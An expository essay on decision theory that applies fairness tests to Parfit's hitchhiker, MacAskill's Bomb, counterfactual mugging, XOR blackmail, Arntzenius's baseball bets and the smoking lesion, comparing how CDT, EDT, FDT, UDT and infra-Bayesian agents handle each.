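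Yudkowsky and Soares call the transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker "precisely equivalent", but an agent left in the desert has nothing to decide, so no policy in the hitchhiker problem corresponds to one-boxing on seeing an empty box. The transparent problem failed the action test because of agents who respond that way. In the hitchhiker problem with a perfect driver, everyone who pays loses $1,000 and everyone left behind loses $1,000,000, so the problem passes both the action test and the policy test. Passing the policy test assumes that the driver responds only to whether the agent would pay, which may not hold if she judges by facial expressions.

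CDT and EDT both advise against paying once the agent is safe in the city, so their followers can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suspect that this comes from how the stories are told, since dying in the desert and money left in a box are both vivid images. They also mention that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. That could be a good reason to treat the cases differently, because someone can think that honesty requires paying even when self-interest doesn't, and the payoffs match only if the value of keeping the promise is left out.

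### MacAskill's Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill set out a harsher case, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and an agent who takes Left will burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had planted the bomb. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

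MacAskill argues that FDT recommends taking Left even though the agent knows this means burning to death. If the agent's algorithm produced "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have produced "Left" too, and there would have been no bomb. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100.

The story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw in Left, and a commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that this matters. The table shows the almost certain result of each policy, followed by the result if the predictor errs.

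| If bomb | If no bomb | Simulation saw a bomb | Simulation saw no bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $0; death after an error | $0; death after an error |
| Left | Right | −$100; death after an error | Death; −$100 after an error |
| Right | Left | −$100; $0 after an error | $0; −$100 after an error |
| Right | Right | −$100 either way | −$100 either way |

If the simulation saw no bomb, the obvious policy of taking Left only when it is safe is best. An agent with this policy sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake, and it then takes Right. The commenter noted that UDT also recommends this policy, so MacAskill's objection doesn't arise.

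If the simulation saw a bomb, the obvious policy almost always costs $100. Always taking Left almost always costs nothing, but has a one in a trillion trillion ($10^{-24}$) chance of death. Always taking Left is therefore better on average unless dying is at least as bad as losing about $10^{26}$ dollars. MacAskill's objection works only if the simulation saw a bomb.

Bomb passes the policy test in both versions, as long as the predictor is equally likely to misread every agent. Each row then gives one distribution of results, whatever the agent's reasons. Bomb fails the action test in both versions, because two agents can both take Left and get different results. For example, suppose the simulation saw a bomb and the predictor then made an error. An agent that always takes Left would die, while an agent that takes Left only when it is safe would find no bomb, take Left and lose nothing.

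### Whether taking Left is rational

Bomb passes the policy test, but that doesn't show that someone who sees the bomb should take Left. MacAskill argues against taking Left using a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would yield, should choose the act with the highest utility. He expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, and replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

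Abram Demski replied in the comments that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. He calls this process the "construction" and thinks we should judge agents by how well they do in the construction as a whole. Bomb's error rate is part of its construction. If the simulation saw a bomb, an agent that would take Left anyway almost never finds a bomb there, and it saves $100. Demski says objecting to the rare death is like objecting to a good bet because it lost.

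Suppose the story said only that Left contains a bomb and Right costs $100, without mentioning a predictor. Demski notes that CDT and EDT would treat this as the same problem, whereas FDT would treat it as a completely different one. The construction can also fail, as it did under the actual-choice rule, where no correct prediction was possible for the agent that one-boxes only on seeing an empty box. Demski thinks such a failure can count in a decision theory's favour, because the theory makes some bad situations impossible.

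MacAskill objects that judging choices by what one expected beforehand gives silly advice in ordinary cases. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill thinks Demski's standard would require this person to order avocado. Demski answers that the standard applies to policies, and the policy with the best prospects is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. This answer seems right, because ordering a sandwich doesn't affect which one a person likes. The standard conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs only when an agent's policy affects what it will observe, as in Bomb.

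The commenter who raised the question about the simulation also gave a selfish reason to take Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, a person who sees one can't tell whether they are the simulation or the original. If they are the simulation, they will vanish whatever they choose, and if they are the original, taking Left will kill them. So someone who cares only about the person having this experience should take Right. UDT can't represent that preference, because its utility function is defined over whole histories of the world, with nobody marked as "me". Another participant replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before looking. The commenter answered that nobody in the story has made such a commitment.

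The two sides compare different groups of agents. Among all agents who enter the problem, those who would take Left on seeing a bomb do better on average. Among agents who find the bomb, those who take Right lose $100 and those who take Left die. The policy test doesn't establish which comparison should guide a choice. MacAskill similarly argues that FDT's success in "fair" problems would prove little even if someone defined that class, because the theories disagree about what counts as doing well in them.

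### Situations that never arise

The policy test doesn't limit how much a payoff can depend on what an agent would do in situations it never meets. Some work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong, suggests a limit. In this theory, agents judge each policy by its worst case. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* defines a Newcombian problem as a rule and a score for each possible course of events. The rule takes a policy and the observations so far and gives the probabilities of the next observation. Every such problem passes the policy test because the rule doesn't refer to the agent's algorithm.

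An infra-Bayesian agent considers every prediction the predictor might have made and judges its policy by the worst of them. It disregards a prediction once its own act contradicts that prediction. Suppose the predictor is perfect and uses the full-box rule. The agent's policy is to one-box if it sees a full box and two-box if it sees an empty one. The agent must consider the case where the predictor predicted two-boxing in both situations. The box would then be empty and the agent would two-box, as predicted. The prediction about a full box would be false, but the agent would never see a full box and so could not contradict it. The policy's worst case is therefore $1,000, the same as for always two-boxing.

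One proposal adds a condition called pseudocausality to the definition of a fair problem. Roughly, it requires that payoffs not depend on what an agent would do after an observation that has no chance of occurring. The argument is that a learning agent should abandon any hypothesis that rules out what it has just seen, so we can't expect it to keep following the policy that would have been best if that hypothesis were true.

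By this standard, the transparent problem with a perfect predictor is unfair even though it passes the policy test. The original problem meets the standard because every agent reaches its only decision. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an infra-Bayesian agent on the original problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, and the agent one-boxed whenever the predictor was accurate enough. The standard is not settled even within infra-Bayesianism, since a later form of the theory recommends one-boxing in a repeated version of the transparent problem that doesn't meet the standard.

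A small chance of predictor error is enough to satisfy the condition. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, even habitual two-boxers will occasionally see a full box, so their response to one is behaviour in a possible situation. Bomb satisfies the condition only because its predictor can make mistakes. If she predicted perfectly by simulating the agent seeing a bomb, an agent that would take Left on seeing a bomb would never see one.

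## Counterfactual mugging and prizes for what one would have paid

With transparent boxes, an agent's own policy can prevent it from making a certain observation. In counterfactual mugging, a coin toss determines which observation the agent makes, and the payoff when the coin lands one way depends on what the agent would have done if it had landed the other way.

The case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor that the agent knows is honest and accurate tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she gives it $10,000 if and only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. The agent will never meet her again, and it first hears of the deal after the coin has landed tails, so it could not bind itself beforehand, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses.

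| Policy if asked | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The average for paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Counterfactual mugging fails the action test. Suppose the coin lands heads for two agents, one that would have paid on tails and one that would have refused. Both do nothing, but the first gets $10,000 and the second gets nothing. With transparent boxes, one could avoid this result by treating taking a full box and taking an empty one as different acts. That doesn't work here, because neither agent acts on heads.

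The case passes the policy test if the predictor reads every agent correctly, because each policy then has one distribution of payoffs. Nesov doesn't say what happens to an agent that would pay with probability $p$. If the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars with probability $p$, the agent gains $4,950p$ dollars on average. If the predictor rewards only agents that are certain to pay, an agent with $p < 1$ loses $50p$ dollars on average. Either rule passes if the predictor treats all agents with the same $p$ alike.

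### Where the problem begins

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair only if the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". If the coin lands heads, the payoff depends on what the agent would have done had it landed tails. Whether that counts as behaviour in the dilemma at hand depends on when the dilemma begins.

| Problem begins | What a policy covers | Payoffs | Policy test |
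|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | The response to tails | Payers: $10,000 or −$100, equally likely. Refusers: $0 | Pass |
| After heads | Nothing | $10,000 for some agents, $0 for others | Fail |
| After tails | Paying or refusing | −$100 for payers, $0 for refusers | Pass |

A problem that begins after the coin lands heads contains no decision, so all agents have the same empty policy but still get different amounts. The prize depends on behaviour in another problem, as when a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. The post-heads problem still passes the all-problems test, because two agents that behave alike in every problem would either both pay on tails or both refuse.

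If the problem begins after the coin lands tails, the agent chooses between losing $100 and losing nothing. This version passes both the action test and the policy test, and agents who refuse to pay do best in it. Agents who pay do best in the version that begins before the toss, which also passes the policy test. Each side can therefore cite a version that is fair by the policy test and in which its own policy does best.

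The published definitions differ on whether payoffs may depend on a response the agent never gets to make. The online entry *fair problem class* lets payoffs depend on agents' "choices and policies", which covers such a response. Yudkowsky's older definition of a decision-determined problem refers to choices the agent has faced or will face, and the agent never faces the request for $100 if the coin lands heads.

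A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay in counterfactual mugging, without asking for anything or offering a choice. On its own, her gift fails the policy test for the same reason as the problem that begins after heads. The commenter then imagined a box that releases No-mega with probability $p$ and otherwise releases the original predictor, who tosses her coin. If the problem begins before the box opens, No-mega's gift is one of its possible outcomes. Payers average $4,950(1-p)$ dollars and refusers average $10,000p$ dollars, so each policy has one distribution of payoffs and the problem passes. Paying is the better policy if $p$ is below about 0.33.

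Demski's rule that a problem should specify how agents come to be in it favours starting before the toss. But Nesov's agent never knew the deal without also knowing the result. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another online post from 2009, raises the question of where the two probabilities of 0.5 in the calculation come from. A reader can assign them, but the agent learns of the coin and how it landed at the same time. Whoever describes the problem therefore chooses whether to start before the toss. They could also start earlier, before it was settled which predictor the agent would meet, and the best policy might then be different.

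### Whether to pay on tails

The argument for refusing is that the coin has already landed, so paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, however, a coin toss can come out differently in different branches of reality, and the agent might pay so that a copy of itself in a heads branch receives the reward. Nesov ruled out this reason for paying by stipulating that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches.

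CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. UDT recommends paying because it evaluates the policy across both outcomes of the coin flip. FDT also recommends paying if the agent's prior gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. Its formula doesn't condition on the observation, so heads still has a weight of 0.5 after the agent has seen tails. The theories disagree less if the game is repeated. Yudkowsky argued that an agent should then pay to improve its chance of winning $10,000 in the next round, which is a reason CDT can accept.

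One of Nesov's commenters defended paying in a single round by imagining the coin landing heads. The predictor says she would have handed over $10,000 but foresaw a refusal, and the agent wishes it had been the sort that pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, the commenter argued, one should want to be that sort of agent, which means actually paying when asked. Another participant replied that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the toss is over and paying can't improve the odds.

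Another commenter compared the case to a lottery. Two tickets are left, each costing $100, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you pay him back? Many people would, and the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will go on living next to Bob, which gives you a reason to repay him that Nesov's agent lacks. The story also lacks the condition that Bob would have kept the winnings if you were the sort of person who wouldn't repay him.

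A symmetric version of the problem gives a better argument for paying. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and she gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| On heads | On tails | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay | Refuse | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | Pay | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 |

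In the symmetric version, agents that always pay get $9,900 and agents that always refuse get nothing, whichever side the coin lands on, so those who refuse can't blame bad luck. They can still answer that each payment is a loss, because if the coin lands heads, an agent that would pay on tails gets $10,000 by refusing and $9,900 by paying. This is the two-boxer's argument, and it has the same weakness, since agents that accept it on both sides end up with nothing. Like the original counterfactual mugging, this version fails the action test and passes the policy test.

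### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Another version replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't worked out. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, she gives the agent $10,000 if and only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. One of these branches is impossible, although the agent may not know which.

If the digit is even, agents that pay lose $100, agents that refuse lose nothing, and the policy test is easy to apply. If it is odd, the prize depends on how the agent would respond to seeing an even digit, which is impossible. If a policy covers only observations that could occur, an agent that would pay and an agent that would refuse have the same policy but get different amounts, so the problem fails the test. It can pass only if policies also cover impossible observations.

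That extension is straightforward if the predictor merely tells the agent that the digit is even, because a program can be run on a false statement as easily as on a true one, and its answer is part of its behaviour. But a participant in the 2012 discussion *should logical probabilities be updateless too* pointed out that an agent might check the digit for itself. If the digit is odd, the agent will find that out, and there may be no fact about what it would have done after verifying that the digit was even.

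The predictor then needs a rule for working out whether the agent would have paid. She could edit the agent's program, replacing the step that calculates whether the digit is even with the answer "even", and see what the edited program does. But then she can treat two agents differently because of how their programs are written. Suppose one agent calculates the answer once and pays if it is "even". Another calculates it twice, by different methods, and pays only if both answers are "even". Both methods work, so the two agents would respond alike to any digit of pi. If the predictor replaces only the first calculation, the first agent pays and the second refuses. Only the first gets the $10,000, so the problem fails the policy test.

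Participants in the same discussion suggested comparing the lengths of proofs. In ordinary logic a false assumption implies everything, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". The predictor would use whichever statement has the shorter proof. One participant asked why an agent should lose out just because there is a very short proof of what the digit is. The rule may also fail the policy test, since the length of a proof about a program can depend on the program's code as well as its behaviour.

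In the logical version, the predictor could also cheat by looking up the digit first and offering the deal only when it lets her collect. A participant proposed that she toss a coin to decide whether to ask about oddness or evenness. Both requests are then possible whatever the digit is, and the problem passes the policy test for the same reason as Nesov's original.

Whether to pay may depend on how hard the digit is to calculate. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the view that an agent unable to calculate the digit should agree to pay. At the other extreme, an agent that has always found the digit obvious would never have wanted to commit to paying.

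The difficult case is an agent that learns the digit later. According to the 2012 discussion, someone who writes a program today, and thinks even and odd equally likely, will probably want it to pay even after it has seen a proof that the digit is even. At that point the program is in effect being asked for money because 2 + 2 = 4. One proposal is to give the program a "logical prior", a set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using when it chooses a policy. A participant objected that one can't consistently be certain of the axioms of arithmetic and give the digit a 50% chance of being odd, since the axioms settle the digit. Another replied that this is reasonable for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

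### Predictors of what would have happened

In July 2026 the decision theorist Stuart Armstrong distinguished two kinds of predictor. A straight predictor, such as the one in the original Newcomb's problem, forecasts what will happen and doesn't visibly change the agent's situation in response. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, as in counterfactual mugging, the transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

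This distinction doesn't match the action test, which counterfactual mugging fails but the hitchhiker problem with a perfect driver passes.

Armstrong argues that counterfactual predictors turn a decision problem into a game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. The proposer must therefore consider what the other player would do if offered very little, even if she never makes that offer. Armstrong thinks one can always redescribe a counterfactual predictor as another player whose rule is the best response to the agent's policy, given suitable preferences.

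Armstrong applies this to MacAskill's Bomb by imagining an extortionist who encrypts a company's data only if she expects the company to pay $100 to recover it. A company that would refuse is usually left alone, but it loses its data if she wrongly expects it to pay. Armstrong regards that loss as part of following a good policy, and says players in games routinely accept a loss in one branch for gains in the others. He had to add the assumption that attacking a company that refuses leaves the extortionist worse off, which gives her a reason to care what the company would do.

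The analogy is weaker for counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed heads, the predictor gains nothing by rewarding an agent that would have paid on tails. Her rule is a best response only if she prefers to reward such agents for its own sake. One can assume that she does, but that assumption restates her rule without explaining it. Calling her a player also doesn't change the result of the policy test, because she still responds only to the agent's policy.

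Armstrong doesn't think the word "rational" settles whether to judge the policy or the choice made in one branch. A policy of never paying ransoms can be rational even if paying would be the rational choice for someone who is already being blackmailed.

### Paying as keeping a commitment

Another proposal from 2026 would stop treating FDT and its relatives as theories of rational choice and call them "commitment theory". It starts from the premise that both sides agree one should bind oneself in advance when doing so brings better results. The proposal is to make a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This is supposed to give the same practical advice as FDT without claiming that paying on tails is itself rational. Its author ultimately prefers a different account, and offers this one to make FDT's advice easier to accept.

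A general commitment suits counterfactual mugging because Nesov's agent hears of the deal too late to make a specific one. An agent that made a general commitment years earlier would pay on tails to keep it, and on heads the predictor could have foreseen this. Because the commitment comes before the toss, the agent has a reason to weigh both outcomes when making it. If an agent has made no such commitment by the time the coin lands tails, adopting one that covers the present request would cost it $100 and gain it nothing.

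The proposal leaves the exact scope of the commitment to future research. The scope matters in the digit-of-pi case because an agent that didn't know the digit when it committed could have expected to gain by including this deal, while an agent that already knew the digit was even could only have expected to lose $100.

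## XOR blackmail and letters sent on a prediction

An agent's policy determines whether it can win a prize in counterfactual mugging, whereas in XOR blackmail the policy determines when the agent receives a letter that is only a request for money.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised the case, and Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with termites. A homeowner hears a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether he would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

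- The house has no termites, and he will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and he will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter arrives if the house has termites or the homeowner would pay, but not both, and the letter explains this rule. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which joins two statements and is true when exactly one of them is true.

The table assumes a 10% chance of termites and a predictor who never errs.

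| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $100,000 |

Termites are equally common under both policies. Payers lose $900 more on average because 90% of them receive the letter and pay $1,000.

The difference is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original version. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent from its source code uses the same rule to decide whether to ask it for $100 million. On average, an agent that would pay loses $100.2 million, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

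### Applying the tests

Let $t$ be 1 if the house has termites and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a$ be 1 if the homeowner pays and 0 if he doesn't. His loss in dollars is

$$1{,}000{,}000t + 1{,}000a.$$

Once $t$ is fixed, the amount a person loses depends only on whether he pays, so XOR blackmail passes the action test. Someone who doesn't pay loses the same amount whether he refused or never received a letter.

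The case also passes the policy test, provided that termites are equally likely whatever kind of agent owns the house. Each row of the table then gives one distribution of losses. A homeowner who would pay with probability $q$ loses $900q$ dollars more on average than one who would refuse, if the predictor can foresee the outcome of his randomising. If she can't, her letter may be false.

The payoff in Newcomb's problem had a similar formula, with $f$ for a full box in place of $t$. The agent's policy determined $f$, but the homeowner's policy has no effect on $t$.

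### Who receives the letter

Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay and another 1,000 would refuse.

| | 1,000 payers | 1,000 refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters received | 900, all at houses without termites | 100, all at houses with termites |
| Average loss among recipients | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among everyone | $100,900 | $100,000 |

Recipients who pay lose $999,000 less than recipients who refuse, but paying doesn't cause this difference. It arises because the 900 recipients who pay have no termites, while the 100 who refuse do. Comparing only recipients also leaves out the 100 payers with termites and the 900 refusers without them, since none of them got a letter.

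The policy test allows this comparison. If the problem begins when the letter arrives, every payer loses $1,000 and every refuser loses $1,000,000, so the problem still passes and payers do best. As in counterfactual mugging, each side can cite a version that passes the test and in which following its advice gives the better result.

A two-boxer might say that the usual comparison in Newcomb's problem has the same flaw, because it compares agents with full boxes to agents with empty ones. But if we count from before the prediction, a perfect predictor fills 1,000 boxes for 1,000 one-boxers and none for 1,000 two-boxers. One-boxers therefore get more full boxes overall, whereas agents who would pay the blackmailer don't have fewer termites overall than agents who would refuse.

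### Why EDT recommends paying

An EDT agent holding the letter pays, because by paying it would learn that the house has no termites and lose $1,000, while by refusing it would learn that the house has termites and lose $1,000,000. Before any letter could arrive, the same agent would have preferred a policy of refusing, because at that point its policy is no evidence about termites. It would have paid up to $900 to bind itself to refuse.

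Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows its own motives will disregard misleading correlations (the "tickle defence"). Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an EDT agent pays here even if it has perfect self-knowledge and already expects to pay. It pays unless it is certain that it won't, since EDT can't evaluate an act to which the agent assigns zero probability. They object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't need someone else to identify the best act and convince the agent that it will choose that act.

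CDT recommends refusing because paying can't remove termites, so it costs $1,000 whether or not the house has them. FDT also recommends refusing, but by comparing policies. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that paying only changes the conditions under which the letter arrives. The paper's formula counts the $1,000 even when no letter comes, which would make a payer's average loss $101,000 instead of $100,900, but refusing is better on either figure.

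Suppose a homeowner with termites gets the letter and refuses to pay. CDT and FDT disagree about what would have happened if he had paid. According to CDT, he would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000. That would mean that a predictor who never errs had made an error. According to FDT, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, but the homeowner would still have had termites.

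This difference affects what the theories recommend in another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop it once it is running. She runs it, and the agent gets a letter, if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

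If the blackmailer always predicts correctly, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose nothing, so the case passes both the action test and the policy test. Once the program is running, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, since paying $1,000 avoids losing $1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing, because an agent that would refuse never gets the letter. The agent's policy determines whether there is a threat here, whereas in XOR blackmail it doesn't affect whether there are termites.

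### Arntzenius's baseball bets

EDT and CDT also diverge in an older case with a similar selection of observations. Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2008) describes an agent who must bet repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, which the Yankees win 90% of the time.

| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
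| Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, a perfect predictor of the games and the agent's choices announces whether the agent will win the bet. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever announcement the agent hears, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average.

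CDT recommends betting on the Yankees, since the bet has no effect on the game. Arntzenius assumes here that the CDT agent has no beliefs about which bet it will place. Without that assumption, an agent could be sure it would bet on the Yankees, hear that it would lose the bet, and infer that the Red Sox were going to win. CDT would then recommend betting on the Red Sox.

The next table shows what happens over 100 typical games.

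| Announcement | Always bets on the Yankees | Always bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | 90 games, +$1 each | 10 games, +$2 each |
| "You will lose" | 10 games, −$2 each | 90 games, −$1 each |
| Total | +$70 | −$70 |

After either announcement, the Red Sox bettor does $1 better per game than the Yankees bettor. But the latter hears good news nine times as often, so it does better overall. Agents who heard the same announcement were betting on different games, just as agents who received the letter own different houses, so comparing only those agents doesn't hold the situation fixed.

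The baseball case passes the action test because once the result of the game is fixed, everyone who makes the same bet gets the same amount. It also passes the policy test as long as agents always bet on the same team.

Agents that switch teams are harder to handle. Suppose an agent would bet on the Yankees if told it will win the bet and on the Red Sox if told it will lose. When the Red Sox win, either announcement would be false. When the Yankees win, either would be true, and the agent gains or loses $1 depending on which it hears. Both problems also arose with transparent boxes under the actual-choice rule. To pass the policy test in full, the case must either exclude such agents or include a rule for what the predictor tells them. XOR blackmail doesn't need an extra rule, because the predictor can always stay silent and her letter depends only on what the agent would do if it received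 one.

### Replies on behalf of EDT

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the baseball example is "subtly incoherent" and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. Schwarz reports that Ahmed also judges the baseball bets by the standard he uses for Newcomb's problem, which compares only agents who know the same things when they choose. By that standard, someone who has been told they will win does better to bet on the Red Sox.

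In XOR blackmail, Ahmed's standard favours comparing only people who receive the letter, and among them, those who pay do better. Schwarz's objection that the standard already assumes EDT applies here too.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, thinks that average returns are little evidence for or against a decision theory, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer concludes that rational choice tends to create wealth in the long run, which is different from ending up wealthy. By that standard, refusing to pay is better in XOR blackmail, even among people who receive the letter, because paying costs $1,000 and has no effect on termites.

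Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", like an ostrich that hides from danger. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) report Ahmed's reply that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but think XOR blackmail still supports Lewis's accusation. They also offer a case they consider stronger because it needs no unusual predictor.

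In their case, captors toss a fair coin and will free a prisoner named John on heads or torture him on tails. Before they act, he sees a red or green light in each of two rounds. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red.

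If John is someone who refuses to pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, it means about an 87% chance, because an earlier payment may be the only reason the light is red. (These figures come from a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, which avoids a dispute about how to reason from repeated experiences.) EDT therefore recommends paying if John cares enough about avoiding torture compared with keeping a dollar. But the captors torture payers exactly as often as refusers, and paying only leads to more red lights.

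This case also passes the policy test, since the coin and John's payments determine what happens to him. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that EDT would probably give different advice if it also required an agent to still prefer its choice once sure of making it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this requirement doesn't help in XOR blackmail, because an EDT agent that is sure it will pay still prefers to pay.

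## The smoking lesion and payoffs set by a common cause

In XOR blackmail, the homeowner's policy is connected to termites only through the letter. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent's choice and the harm it fears have a common cause, a medical condition that makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the smoking lesion problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, set it in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Some people have a lesion in an artery that makes them love smoking. The lesion also gives them a 99% chance of a lung cancer that is always fatal, while people without the lesion have a 1% chance. Nobody can observe or control whether they have the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The table gives the average value of each act.

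| Act | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| Refrain | $10,000 | $990,000 |

For example, a smoker with the lesion has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, worth $10,000 on average, and gets another $1,000 from smoking.

CDT recommends smoking, because smoking adds $1,000 in either column and can't affect which column the agent is in. EDT in its standard form recommends refraining, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. FDT, like CDT, recommends smoking.

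### The same probabilities as Newcomb's problem

Gibbard and Harper saw that an EDT agent can use the same probabilities here as in Newcomb's problem, with the names changed. Yudkowsky and Soares spell out the renaming, which amounts to this:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Two-box or one-box | Smoke or refrain |
| Disposed to two-box or to one-box | Lesion or no lesion |
| Forecast right (99%) or wrong (1%) | Usual result of having or lacking the lesion (99%) or the unusual one (1%) |
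| Forecast of two-boxing or of one-boxing | Cancer or no cancer |
| Opaque box empty or full | Dead or alive |

In the original probabilities, everyone who two-boxes is disposed to two-box. After the renaming, everyone who smokes has the lesion and everyone who refrains lacks it. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the lesion makes people love smoking. Smokers then average $11,000 and refrainers $990,000, the same as two-boxers and one-boxers when the predictor is right 99% of the time. An EDT agent that one-boxes because of those averages will therefore refrain from smoking.

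A CDT agent can also reuse its model of Newcomb's problem for the smoking lesion, since in both cases one act adds $1,000 and can't affect the million. An FDT agent can't reuse its model, because that model has an arrow from the output of its decision function to the forecast, and cancer doesn't depend on any decision function's output.

Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, which is defensible only if a lesion differs from a predictor in a relevant way.

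### Three readings of the lesion

The policy test gives different verdicts depending on how the lesion is related to the agent.

Suppose every agent gets the lesion by chance with the same probability $\lambda$, however it thinks and whatever it would do. In dollars, smokers average $991{,}000 - 980{,}000\lambda$ and refrainers average $990{,}000 - 980{,}000\lambda$. Each policy has one distribution of payoffs, so the case passes the policy test. It also passes the action test, because once the lesion and the cancer are fixed, only the act affects the payoff. But smokers now have the lesion no more often than refrainers do, so the choice is no longer evidence about cancer. EDT then recommends smoking as well, and the theories no longer disagree about the case.

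Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat the lesion as part of the agent. In their formal model, the lesion determines which of two utility functions the agent has. An agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, and an agent without it values smoking at −$1. Neither can tell which utility function it has.

The case then fails the policy test. Two agents that always pick the alphabetically first option will both refrain, because "refrain" comes before "smoke". If only one has the lesion, that agent has a 99% chance of cancer and the other a 1% chance. Their preferences never influence what they do, so they also behave alike in every other problem, and the case fails the all-problems test too. It also fails the action test, since the lesion is now a trait of the agent and not an outside chance event.

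The renamed probabilities suggest another reading, in which the lesion correlates with the act across the whole population. If that holds for every agent that could face the problem, smokers average $11,000, refrainers average $990,000, and the case passes the policy test. But the lesion works by making people love smoking, and someone who loves smoking can still refrain. Such a person would act like the other refrainers but have a 99% chance of cancer. So the pattern may hold for everyone who has faced the choice but not for everyone who could, as in Yudkowsky's vaccine example. The case passes only if the story rules out such people.

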